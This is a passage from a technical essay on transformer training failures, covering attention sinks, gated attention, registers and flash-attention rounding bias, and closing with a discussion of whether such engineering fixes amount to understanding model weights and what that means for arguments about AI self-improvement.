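$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(z)+\gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, a share of 0.5 becomes 0.485, and any share below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A clipped share also passes back no gradient, so it no longer pushes the gap wider.

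The other method, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that a small added network computes from the current token. When this number is near 0, the head outputs almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. The table compares the trained models before and after 8-bit quantization. Lower perplexity and higher accuracy are better.

| Model | Attention | Before quantization | After quantization | Largest activation |
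|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (perplexity) | Ordinary | 4.49 | 1,294 | 735 |
| | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 4.52 | 21.5 |
| | Gated | 4.45 | 4.65 | 39.2 |
| OPT-125M (perplexity) | Ordinary | 15.84 | 21.18 | 340 |
| | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 37.20 | 63.2 |
| | Gated | 15.55 | 16.02 | 8.7 |
| Vision transformer (accuracy) | Ordinary | 80.75% | 69.24% | 359 |
| | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 79.77% | 73.7 |
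| | Gated | 81.01% | 79.82% | 79.8 |

In BERT, letting shares reach exactly zero removed the outliers, but letting them reach exactly one made almost no difference. These results support the explanation particularly well because it predicts both.

On OPT, clipped softmax made the quantized model worse than it was with ordinary softmax, and the researchers say they can't explain why. Gating worked better, but quantization still raised the perplexity of a gated model with 1.3 billion weights from 12.21 to 29.95. The ordinary model's perplexity after quantization was 989.6.

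In the earlier cases, engineers mostly limited a number that had grown too large. Here they changed the architecture because of a hypothesis about what certain heads were doing. The hypothesis was fairly general and didn't require knowing what any head did when it was active. Still, using it to change the architecture is closer to understanding the model than plotting a maximum is.

Massive activations can also cause numerical errors without quantization. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how those in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number fp16 can hold, roughly 65,500. This produced infinite values when running the model and undefined gradients when fine-tuning it.

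### Registers in vision models

Vision transformers, which have no first word, develop something similar in plain parts of an image. Researchers at Meta noticed it because their DINOv2 model, though otherwise better than its predecessor, did poorly with a method that finds objects from a model's internal features. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) measured the length of each image patch's final vector and found that about 2 percent of patches had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches looked much like their neighbours and were often in plain backgrounds. The long vectors appeared only in the three largest model sizes, after about a third of training.

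The long vectors contained less information about their own patch but more about the whole image. A simple classifier given one of them identified aircraft types with 79.1 percent accuracy, compared with 17.1 percent for a vector from an ordinary patch. The researchers concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches as storage. When they added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end, the long vectors disappeared from the patches.

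In DINOv2, registers raised classification accuracy from 84.3 to 84.8 percent and a score for labelling image regions from 46.6 to 47.9. The object-finding method's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one standard test. With registers, the method also did much better on a second model but slightly worse on a third, OpenCLIP.

It's less clear that registers work as storage. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the contents of all the registers, in every layer, with averages over 10,000 images. This removed all information specific to the current image, yet the largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0 percent. For classification, at least, the registers mainly seem to supply constants. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds registers to trained models without retraining and likewise suggests that the registers' main role may be to hold large activations.

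The fix has lasted despite the uncertainty about its explanation. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four registers by default.

### Learned sink terms and gates in language models

OpenAI's open-weight models use the learned denominator term. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which lets it attend to no token. With 36 layers of 64 heads, this adds only 2,304 numbers to a model with 116.8 billion weights. The term is probably most useful in the alternate layers that attend only to the latest 128 tokens, where the first token of a long text isn't available as a sink. The card's description of the architecture doesn't report the term's effect, so OpenAI's choice is better evidence that it found the idea sensible than that the term improves a model.

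Gated attention has much better evidence. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants in models with up to 15 billion weights. The best one multiplies each entry of a head's output by a gate that depends on the current token:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ is the token's normalized vector, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The gates averaged only 0.116, which fits the idea that most heads have little to contribute at most tokens. The table shows the effect in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens. The last column gives the largest activation, averaged over all layers.

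| Variant | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Gate on each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| The same, but never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |

The gate added 201 million weights, but adding the same number through more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A version with one gate per head added only 1.6 million weights and lowered it to 5.792.

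Removing sinks can't account for the whole improvement. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't shut a head off, and it left the sinks nearly intact, yet it produced almost half of the gain in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the gate's nonlinearity. A head normally applies its value and output matrices with nothing nonlinear in between, so the two act as a single low-rank matrix. The gate adds a nonlinear step between them, so they no longer combine into one.

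Gating also made training more stable. The team trained a model with 1.7 billion weights and 48 layers on a trillion tokens. Without the gate, it reached a perplexity of 7.363 at a peak learning rate of 0.0053 and diverged at 0.008. With the gate, it trained at both rates and reached a slightly better perplexity, 7.078, at the higher one. In a longer run on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate nearly eliminated loss spikes. The researchers suggest that smaller activations lead to smaller rounding errors in bf16, but they didn't test this by changing the precision.

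The largest differences appeared on long texts. The team first trained both models on texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, the models scored almost the same on a retrieval test, 79.5 without the gate and 79.8 with it, so sinks evidently did little harm at lengths the models had trained on. The team then extended the range to 128,000 tokens by rescaling how the models encode positions, without further training. At 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. The ordinary model's score at 32,000 tokens also fell to 37.9, while the gated model scored 72.9. The team guesses that the ordinary model depended on a finely adjusted sink, which the rescaling disturbed.

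### Separating sinks from massive activations

The value gate in the Qwen experiments removed most of the massive activations but left a substantial sink, which suggests that sinks don't require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this more directly by training a series of models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio measures how common sinks are across a model's attention heads.

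| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each attention and feedforward part | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gates that depend on the current token | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gates with fixed learned values | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
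| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalization suppressed massive activations but kept the sinks, and a variant with QK-norm reduced the largest activation to 92 with a sink ratio of 42 percent. Training without short contexts made sinks much rarer but increased the largest activation tenfold. Neither phenomenon is therefore necessary for the other.

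This is consistent with massive activations producing sinks in ordinary models, but it means they are one of several ways to produce them. With the usual normalization, a huge activation easily gives a token a constant key. When the design rules that out, the model learns another way to mark the first token.

### Whether softmax makes sinks necessary

Ran-Milo's paper proves that sinks are necessary for a small artificial task, though its title, which calls them provably necessary, seems to contradict the gating studies. Each text in the task has a start token, many ordinary tokens and one trigger. The model must output the average of all the tokens since the start when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

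Suppose a one-layer softmax model solves this task with an error of at most $\eta$, and let $V$ be the matrix that turns a token's vector $x$ into what the head adds. If an ordinary token gets a share of at least $\gamma$ at some position without a trigger, its contribution there still has to be nearly zero, so

$$\gamma\,\lVert V x\rVert \lesssim \eta$$

If $\gamma$ stays fixed while the error $\eta$ is close to zero, $V$ must erase the token. But at the trigger, the model must include the token in its average, so $V$ must also preserve it. Both requirements can be met only if $\gamma$ shrinks along with the error. Nearly all the attention must then go to the start token, whose contribution can safely be zero.

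Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task perfectly without a sink. It replaces softmax with a function that sets negative logits to zero and doesn't force the shares to add up to one. In experiments, trained softmax models developed strong sinks on this task, but models with the other function did not. For deeper softmax networks, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

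The theorem is compatible with the gating results. It requires total attention to stay above a fixed amount, and a gate or a learned denominator term removes that requirement. Ran-Milo explicitly excludes gated attention from the claim. The 7-billion-weight experiments also fit the theorem, because gates removed sinks only when they could respond to the current token. A gate with a fixed value can't turn a head on for an apostrophe and off for every other token.

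The experiment without short contexts is harder to reconcile with this account, since a head should sometimes have nothing to retrieve in a long text too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words, by taking up attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. Long texts may instead offer a substitute for sinks. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a thousand tokens outputs an average that changes little between queries, which may be almost as harmless as outputting nothing. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

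Some evidence also suggests that sinks are useful to models that have them. In the same series of runs, badly chosen optimizer settings usually made sinks rarer. For example, raising Adam's $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.999 cut the sink ratio from 46.0 to 20.9 percent and worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7. But this is only a correlation, and gated models did well with almost no sinks.

Shi and colleagues weakened the sinks in trained models, without removing them, by masking some of the dimensions that normalization amplifies most before attention. In a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, this raised scores on five tests by 0.1 to 0.9 points with no further training. They conclude that sinks are useful but dominate attention too much, and that reducing them works better than eliminating them. The gains are small, and the conclusion may apply only to models that learned to rely on sinks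 during training. A developer starting a new model can instead give its attention heads a gate from the beginning.

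## A training failure traced to rounding errors in flash attention

In one case, researchers traced a training failure to single additions. From 2023 on, users of nanoGPT, a popular open-source program for training the small 2019 model GPT-2, reported that runs using flash attention in bf16 went well for several thousand steps and then diverged. Switching to ordinary attention or to 32-bit numbers prevented the failures but slowed training, and for more than two years nobody could explain them. In October 2025, Qiu and Yao, at Tsinghua University, published a diagnosis.

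### What flash attention stores

Flash attention works through the keys and values in blocks. For each query it keeps the largest logit so far, $m$, and two running sums, which it divides at the end to get the head's output:

$$\bar p_j = e^{z_j - m}, \qquad o = \frac{\sum_j \bar p_j v_j}{\sum_j \bar p_j}$$

When a block contains a new maximum, the program rescales both sums. In exact arithmetic the result is the same as in ordinary attention.

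The backward pass then computes the gradients. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $u_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output $o_i$. The gradient for the attention logit $z_{ij}$ is

$$A_{ij}\,(u_i \cdot v_j - \delta_i), \qquad \delta_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(u_i \cdot v_j)$$

The average $\delta_i$ appears because raising one share lowers the others. Since $o_i$ is the sum of the value vectors weighted by $A_{ij}$, this average equals $u_i \cdot o_i$, so flash attention computes it from the output it stored earlier. But it stored that output in bf16, so any rounding error in $o_i$ passes into $\delta_i$ and then into the gradient of every logit in the row.

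### Narrowing the search

Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure in a GPT-2 model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. They recorded the batches from a failing run and used them in the same order in every later run, so differences in the data couldn't explain a different outcome.

The researchers first tested whether splitting the text into blocks caused the failure, by using one block as long as the whole text. The loss still exploded. They then plotted the spectral norm of the weights in every layer, and the attention weights in layer 2 stood out. Using flash attention only in layer 2 still caused the failure, and switching only that layer to ordinary attention prevented it.

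Then they replaced one operation at a time. The run became stable when they computed $\delta_i$ from the full sum instead of the shortcut. It was also stable with the shortcut if they computed the output in 32 bits and left everything else in bf16. They used the norms of the query weights to identify six heads, and computing the outputs of just those six in 32 bits was enough to keep the run stable. Finally, they traced the fault to the sum $\sum_j \bar p_j v_j$.

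Up to this point they had used statistics to decide where to look and swaps to check their guess. Computing one sum in 32 bits had already fixed the run, so they could have stopped there. The mechanistic analysis began when they asked how such small errors could make the run fail.

### Errors that add up

Suppose rounding makes $\delta_i$ too large by $e_i$. Every logit gradient in the row is then too small by $A_{ij}e_i$. Adding up the effects on the query, and then over all $N$ tokens, gives the error in the gradient of the query weights:

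$$G_{\text{exact}} - G_{\text{bf16}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\, \bar k_i\, x_i^\top, \qquad \bar k_i = \sum_j A_{ij} k_j$$

Here $\alpha$ is the usual scaling factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, $x_i$ is the vector that enters the attention layer at token $i$, and $\bar k_i$ is the average of the keys that the token attends to. The matrix $\bar k_i x_i^\top$ sets the direction in which token $i$ changes the weights, and the number $e_i$ sets the size and sign of that change.

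If these matrices pointed in unrelated directions, or the $e_i$ had random signs, the errors would mostly cancel. Qiu and Yao found neither. The matrices looked alike across tokens and training steps, so they replaced them all with one shared matrix $R$:

$$G_{\text{exact}} - G_{\text{bf16}} \approx \alpha\, R \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

The sum of the $e_i$ also stayed positive over the hundred steps examined before the explosion. A thousand positive errors of size 1 add up to 1,000, whereas with random signs they would typically add up to about 32 in either direction.

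The formula also implies that positive errors add multiples of $\bar k_i x_i^\top$ to the query weights, because training moves weights against the gradient. This turns each query further towards the keys it already attends to. Attention becomes more concentrated, which causes more bf16 rounding errors of the same kind.

### Why the rounding leans one way

Rounding to the nearest number is supposed to be unbiased, even for ties. When a result lies exactly halfway between two bf16 numbers, the computer rounds it to the one whose last bit is 0, so ties round up about as often as down.

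*Low-Precision Attention May Suffer from Biased Rounding Errors* (Su, 2025) explains how rounding in attention can be biased despite this rule when a sum has two large terms and one tiny one. For example, bf16 can represent both −2.34375 and −2.359375. Their sum, −4.703125, is exactly halfway between the neighbouring bf16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875, so the rule for ties rounds it to −4.6875. Adding a third term of −0.0009 means the sum is no longer a tie, and it rounds to −4.71875. If all the terms have the same sign, the tiny one always makes what would have been a tie round away from zero.

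Attention often produces such sums. The largest logit in a row has $\bar p_j = e^0 = 1$, so its value vector enters the sum unchanged, without the extra digits that would make a tie unlikely. If a second logit is within about 0.002 of the maximum, bf16 rounds its $\bar p_j$ to 1 as well. The remaining tokens contribute the tiny terms. Attention sinks make these sums more likely because their logits are very high.

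In the head that Qiu and Yao studied most closely, the values in one dimension were mostly negative, so rounding made the output there too negative. The gradient $u_i$ was also negative in that dimension, so its product with the rounding error was positive, which made $\delta_i$ too large again and again.

### Removing the bias

Subtracting the same constant from every logit in a row doesn't change the softmax, so the program doesn't have to subtract the maximum, $m$. The modified version subtracts a different value when two or more logits in a row equal the maximum, within a small tolerance. If $m$ is positive, it subtracts $\beta m$, with $\beta$ between 2 and 8. If $m$ is negative, it subtracts nothing.

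With two tied logits of 3 and $\beta = 2$, both values of $\bar p_j$ become $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, instead of 1. The final division restores the correct shares. The products now have many more digits, so ties are rare and rounding errors go in both directions. A small fixed shift didn't work because it made $\bar p_j$ round consistently in one direction. Shifting every row would also be dangerous, since a single very large maximum could turn all the $\bar p_j$ into zeros.

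With this change, Qiu and Yao trained GPT-2 for 600,000 steps, once with AdamW (a version of Adam) and once with Muon. They also trained a larger GPT-2 with it for 100,000 steps. None of the runs exploded. The test is convincing because the change does nothing in exact arithmetic, so it could only have helped by altering the rounding.

This explanation is far more detailed than those for most loss spikes, but it concerns the arithmetic of training. Qiu and Yao didn't need to find out what the six heads attend to or what the features in $R$ represent. They also found similar matrices and tied maxima in Llama 3.1 8B, but didn't claim that that model would fail.

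### Later tests of the diagnosis

Su, who worked on Kimi K2, noted that its problems with large logits had also begun in the second attention layer. But the rounding account doesn't explain why those problems affected layers 2 to 4 in Kimi K2 and only layer 2 in GPT-2, or why Muon made them worse. Su also asks whether the rounding bias causes the instability or results from it. The bias requires attention to be concentrated on a few tokens, but in a healthy small model that Su checked, the top token received less than 0.2 of the attention on average, so a run with many tied maxima may already be unstable.

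*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the collapse with a program based on Qiu and Yao's published code, which keeps flash attention's running sums in bf16. Standard versions keep them in 32 bits. All six runs with bf16 sums collapsed within 1,400 steps, while two runs with standard flash attention and two with PyTorch's built-in version had not collapsed when they ended at about 4,900 steps. Those four runs were too short to rule out a later failure, since Qiu and Yao's run failed at around step 7,000, but one run of the same program with 32-bit sums had still not collapsed after 103,400 steps. nanoGPT normally uses PyTorch's built-in version, so the failures originally reported may have had a different cause.

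The same study strongly supports the claim that the errors do harm by adding up. In runs that kept the low-precision forward pass, Xie and colleagues injected the rounding error into the backward pass, and all five runs collapsed. When they randomized the signs of the error but kept its size, none of the four runs collapsed. All three runs collapsed when they halved the error without changing its signs.

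Standard software can fail in a related way. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 450 million weights using FlashAttention-3. Training was stable for 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 higher than with 32-bit attention. When they froze the model and recomputed the backward pass of just two attention layers in 32 bits, the gradient norm fell by more than two orders of magnitude, which means nearly all of the gradient had been numerical error.

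Part of the error came from the stored output, as in Qiu and Yao's account, though through a different rounding step. Fixing that step stopped the explosion, but in the affected layers the error in the query gradients was still larger than the gradients themselves. The remaining error arises later, because rounding keeps the logit gradients in each row from summing to zero as they would in exact arithmetic. A vector shared by all the keys then affects the query's gradient, when it should cancel out.

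In an example from the paper, the logit gradients are $1 + 3/1024$, $-1$, $-3/1024$ and $0$. In bf16 the first rounds to 1, so the sum is $-3/1024$ instead of zero. If all four keys have the value 65,536 in the same coordinate and the scaling factor is 1/8, the query's gradient in that coordinate is −24, when it should be 0.

Chen and colleagues remove the sum left over after rounding, which adds 4.7 percent to training time and gives the same final loss as 32-bit attention. Without this second repair, typical attention logits in the two layers reached 40,000 to 50,000, but they stayed below 10 when the gradients were accurate. Rounding errors therefore caused the logits to grow, at least in this model. Qiu and Yao's method and Kimi K3's practice of keeping the attention output in 32 bits can't fix the second error, because they change only the forward pass.

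Query-key normalization (QK-norm) works against a wider range of faults. Xie and colleagues rounded the gradients of the feedforward weights to 4 bits and left attention unchanged, and the query weights still grew out of control. QK-norm kept these runs stable without removing the fault. They also compared remedies switched on partway through a failing run. QK-norm rescued the run, but with Qiu and Yao's change, one run got stuck at a loss of 6.45 and the other collapsed. Qiu and Yao had used their change from the first step, so this doesn't contradict their result, but it fits Su's worry about intervening too late.

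### Monitors for hidden rounding faults

If biased errors keep pushing the weights in the same few directions, the push should be visible in the weight updates. Huang and colleagues turned this into a prediction. Over $n$ samples, the errors add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j R_j = nM + O(\sqrt n)$$

where $R_j$ is the direction matrix of sample $j$ and $M$ is the average of $e_j R_j$. The consistent part grows in proportion to $n$ and the random part only with its square root, so $M$ eventually dominates.

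Their monitor computes the change in the attention weights over the last 500 steps, $\Delta W$, and measures how many directions it spreads across. One measure is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values of $\Delta W$ divided by the largest squared singular value. Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4, while values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.03.

To create a fault, the researchers cut the numbers entering the backward pass down to two, one or no fraction bits. In the harshest run, the loss began to rise at about step 19,000. At step 15,000, the stable rank of the updates was already down to 51 percent of its value in a healthy run. The stable rank of the weights was still at 96 percent of the healthy value, because everything learned earlier hid the recent change. The size of the updates was 104 percent of the healthy value, and the model's score on a reasoning test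 was still improving.

Measuring the change in the product of the query and key weights helped with milder faults, since attention logits depend on that product. With one fraction bit left, the loss began to rise at step 36,000. A thousand steps earlier, a related measure of spread was already lower than in the healthy run, by 25.8 percent for the product and 16.6 percent for the separate weights.

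Huang and colleagues built a second monitor, this one for mixture-of-experts routers, which tracks the entropy of each token's probabilities over the experts. Under the harshest attention fault, this entropy was within 0.6 percent of its healthy value at step 15,000, so comparing the two monitors can help locate a problem.

These tests all had a healthy twin run for comparison, which a developer training one large model wouldn't have. A low stable rank alone is weak evidence of a problem, because healthy updates can also be concentrated in a few directions. Similarly, when Xie and colleagues measured how consistently the query and key updates pointed the same way, healthy runs looked like runs that later failed, because updates in ordinary learning are consistent too.

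They went back to attention logits and built a monitor that takes the largest logit for each query, averages these within each layer, and permanently switches on QK-norm when any layer's average passes 30. In six matched pairs of runs with the bf16 fault, all six runs without the monitor collapsed and none of the runs with it did. The monitor also switched on QK-norm in a run with no fault, but that run ended with nearly the same loss as one that had used QK-norm from the start.

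## Whether such measurement counts as understanding the weights

A monitor that switches on QK-norm when attention logits pass a threshold can save a training run even if nobody knows what the model's attention heads do. The monitor's designers clearly understand something about the network, but it's less clear that they understand its weights. The difference matters for an old argument that progress in AI will slow because intelligence is so hard to understand. In a newer version, an AI couldn't improve itself without understanding its own weights.

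### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence by about 2045. Allen and Greaves thought faster computers wouldn't be enough, because someone would also have to create the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways to get that software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch.

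According to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments, Allen and Greaves believed that nobody could write this software without a deep understanding of cognition. They expected that understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists get further into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and their theories become more complicated. *The Complexity Brake*, on Arnold Kling's blog, quotes a passage in which they say that a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, while evolution has shaped every circuit in the brain individually.

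Allen and Greaves wrote about brains, and others have since applied similar reasoning to neural network weights. New Savanna's *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a blog post, is mostly a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. The blogger asks whether an AI could ever see its own code from the outside, as a programmer does. Claude answers that weights aren't readable the way code is. A programmer sees variable names and logical steps, but a model inspecting its own weights would find hundreds of billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Claude adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents any system from fully analyzing itself.

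Some people who take rapid self-improvement seriously connect it with self-understanding. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. The online post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* warns that an AI that understood its own network could turn itself into an ordinary algorithm, then improve that algorithm with "pen and paper", without expensive training. This argument presents understanding as a shortcut to self-improvement, which is a weaker claim than saying it is necessary.

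### Replies to the argument

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was thinking of brain scans, but developers built large language models by training networks on text, and they still understand very little about how those networks work. Allen and Greaves's argument gave little reason to expect that developers could get this far without a science of cognition, though they could answer that their claim isn't strictly refuted because these models haven't brought about a singularity.

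The argument from Gödel is weaker. He proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He didn't show that these include anything an engineer needs, and recording the largest attention logit requires no proof. An AI could also study a copy of itself or a planned successor, as a surgeon can study brains like her own.

Weights are largely unreadable today, but developers rarely improve a model by reading them. They change the training program, which is ordinary code. QK-norm takes a few lines of that code, and the z-loss adds one term to the loss. Even QK-Clip, which edits weights directly, only multiplies them by a number that depends on the largest logit.

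The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects essay, defends a version of the complexity brake that doesn't depend on reading weights. He accepts that AI agents are already good at lowering a single measure such as the loss. But developing a leading model means balancing many measures at once, and he thinks that thousands of similar agents would mostly repeat one another's ideas. People would also still decide who gets the computing power. He illustrates the limits of adding agents with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture. If $n$ agents can divide a share $p$ of the work equally, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

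$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

With $p = 0.9$, ten agents make the job 5.3 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents can make it 10 times as fast. This limit seems a better argument for slow progress than the one about weights, and it would still apply if we could read every weight in the model.

### Standards for understanding

Philosophers of science have proposed several standards for understanding. James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* ties explanation to intervention. To explain an outcome, you have to know how it would have differed if you had changed something else, and your change must affect the outcome only through that thing. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one, so the reading doesn't explain the storm.

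Zhai and colleagues provided evidence that large attention logits can cause instability and are not merely a sign of it. When they multiplied a healthy run's logits by ten early in training, the run became unstable. The success of QK-norm is weaker evidence, because QK-norm changes more than the size of the logits, and tests by Rybakov and colleagues suggest that part of its benefit comes from something else.

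Two other philosophers emphasize what a person can do with an explanation. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory clear enough that they can see its consequences without an exact calculation. Bai and colleagues' account of loss spikes meets this standard well, because once you know that Adam's second-moment estimate can lag behind the gradients, you can see that giving the estimate a shorter memory should help. Alison Hills argues that people who understand why something happens can apply the explanation to similar cases. By her standard, an engineer who knows a remedy for only one model doesn't yet understand the problem.

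Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what networks compute, usually want to know more. For example, Gao and colleagues studied how a small model closes a quotation and identified what individual neurons represent.

These standards suggest five tests. Researchers should be able to predict a failure, control it, explain why the remedy works, apply that explanation to new cases, and say what the weights involved represent.

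### The seven cases compared

The table applies these tests to the seven cases. The last column lists the tests researchers can pass today, counting explanations they found after the fix.

| Case | What engineers measured | What they knew when they adopted the fix | What researchers explained later | Tests passed today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss spikes | Loss, then gradients and update sizes | Going back to a checkpoint and skipping batches worked | Adam's outdated average makes steps too large | Prediction (a few steps ahead), control (partly), explanation (in small models) |
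| QK-norm | Largest attention logit | Failing runs had huge logits and nearly one-hot attention | Queries and keys grow longer, and softmax saturation isn't the whole cause | Prediction, control, explanation (partly), transfer (partly) |
| QK-Clip | Largest logit in each head | Logits exploded in a small subset of heads under Muon | Muon's equal singular values probably let weights grow | Control, explanation (partly) |
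| Z-loss | Logarithm of the softmax denominator | Drifting logits could cause rounding errors | Adam causes the drift, and rounding makes it harmful | Control, explanation (mostly), transfer (partly) |
| Outlier features | Activations of 6 or more | A few dimensions held them, and predictions depended on those dimensions | Adam lines them up with single dimensions, and training settings affect their size | Control, explanation (partly), representation (slightly) |
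| Attention sinks | Perplexity and attention shares | Deleting the first tokens ruined predictions, whatever the tokens were | Early layers mark the first token, and idle heads attend to it | Control, explanation (mostly), transfer, representation (partly) |
| Flash attention | Weight norms, then the effect of replacing single operations | Higher precision helped, and later how biased rounding built up | Errors do harm by adding up, and a second rounding error exists | Control, explanation, transfer (partly) |

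Some of these grades are debatable. The warning sign in the CLIP study came at most eight steps before a loss spike, which is prediction only in a narrow sense. Outlier features fail the prediction test because Vlassis and colleagues found that the size of a model's outliers was a poor guide to its accuracy after quantization. QK-norm only partly passes the transfer test. It works in both image and language models, but a logit level that signals instability in one model can be normal in another.

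### Evidence that engineers understood the failures

Wortsman and colleagues correctly predicted that a larger model would diverge by extending a curve of maximum logits. This is the best evidence that such measurement counts as understanding, because the prediction could have been wrong. It is possible to predict well from a curve without a theory behind it, so this result alone doesn't explain the divergence, but the same researchers could also prevent it.

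Their fixes were also targeted. Output logits still drifted in models that already had QK-norm, and adding the z-loss stopped the drift. If QK-norm had just made training gentler overall, it should have helped with both problems. Once Wortsman and colleagues had applied both fixes, a longer warm-up, different weight decay and the μParam scaling rules usually made little difference to the range of learning rates at which models trained stably, though they still affected how well models did within that range. This suggests that the two fixes removed the main limits on stability in those models.

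The flash attention experiments come closest to Woodward's ideal. Xie and colleagues stopped the collapse by randomizing the signs of the rounding errors without changing their size, so they changed almost nothing except the proposed cause.

An explanation can also lead to better measurements. Huang and colleagues recommend first finding where in the network's internal state a fault leaves a lasting trace, then deriving mathematically what the trace should look like, and only then building a monitor for it. They built their flash attention monitor this way.

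### Evidence that they didn't

Being able to remove a symptom isn't enough to count as understanding. In their study of output logits, Chen and colleagues found that they could remove visible loss spikes by ignoring as few as 0.2 percent of tokens, the ones with the highest loss, but the model learned less well. They describe restarts, skipped data and changes to the learning rate as treating symptoms too. An engineer who judged these methods only by the loss curve might conclude that the problem was under control.

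In every case except flash attention, engineers also had a working fix before anyone had established the cause. Even with flash attention, users already had slower workarounds. Bai and colleagues' account of the timing of PaLM's loss spikes came more than three years after the fix.

Researchers then had to revise several of the explanations. The ViT-22B team focused on attention that had become almost one-hot, but Wortsman and colleagues saw the same instability without a softmax. The explanation for the z-loss also changed. Researchers first traced the drift in output logits to Adam, and later Chen and colleagues traced the harm to rounding. Developers used the same penalty throughout, so its success can't have depended on having the right explanation.

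Scientists often revise good theories, so revision doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding. The later explanations also had practical value. Chen and colleagues knew that Adam caused the drift, so they trained the output layer with plain momentum, which kept training stable at learning rates where the z-loss failed. This supports the idea that explanations help engineers find better fixes, but it doesn't show that engineers need explanations to find any fixes at all.

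The cases mostly fail the test of explaining what the weights represent. None of the seven fixes depended on such an explanation when engineers adopted it. Research on attention sinks has since come closest to providing one, with Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracing how particular weights mark the first token. Some evidence also suggests that outlier dimensions help predict frequent words. But both findings came after a working fix, and they concern only a tiny part of what the model has learned.

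### Training dynamics and learned content

A reasonable middle view is that engineers understand how training behaves but not what the model has learned. Keeping a printing press from jamming requires knowing about rollers and ink, but not reading the books. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' account of loss spikes doesn't cover what the model learns at any step.

A neural network resembles both the brains and the computers that Allen and Greaves contrasted. Its layers repeat the same few operations, like the regular arrays of a computer, but training adjusts each weight individually, somewhat as evolution shaped the circuits of the brain. Nearly all the fixes act on the repeated operations. A normalization step or a rounding rule is the same in every layer, so engineers can analyze it once, regardless of what the individual weights represent. The complexity brake may therefore slow interpretability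 research without slowing this kind of engineering much.

There is no sharp line between such measurement and understanding the weights. Output logits drift partly because of the text itself, in which some words are much more common than others. Attention sinks are an even clearer case of overlap, since the model learns them during training. To design gates that make sinks unnecessary, researchers had to understand, at least roughly, that certain heads often had nothing to retrieve.

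Understanding the dynamics also isn't enough to predict all of a fix's effects. QK-norm limits logits, but Bertsch and colleagues found that it can make models worse at long texts, which was barely visible in the training loss. An engineer could have known exactly why logits grow and still not have predicted this harm. Engineers found it by testing finished models on long texts, which again didn't require reading the weights. But they had to know which abilities to test, and a fix may have other harmful effects that nobody has looked for.

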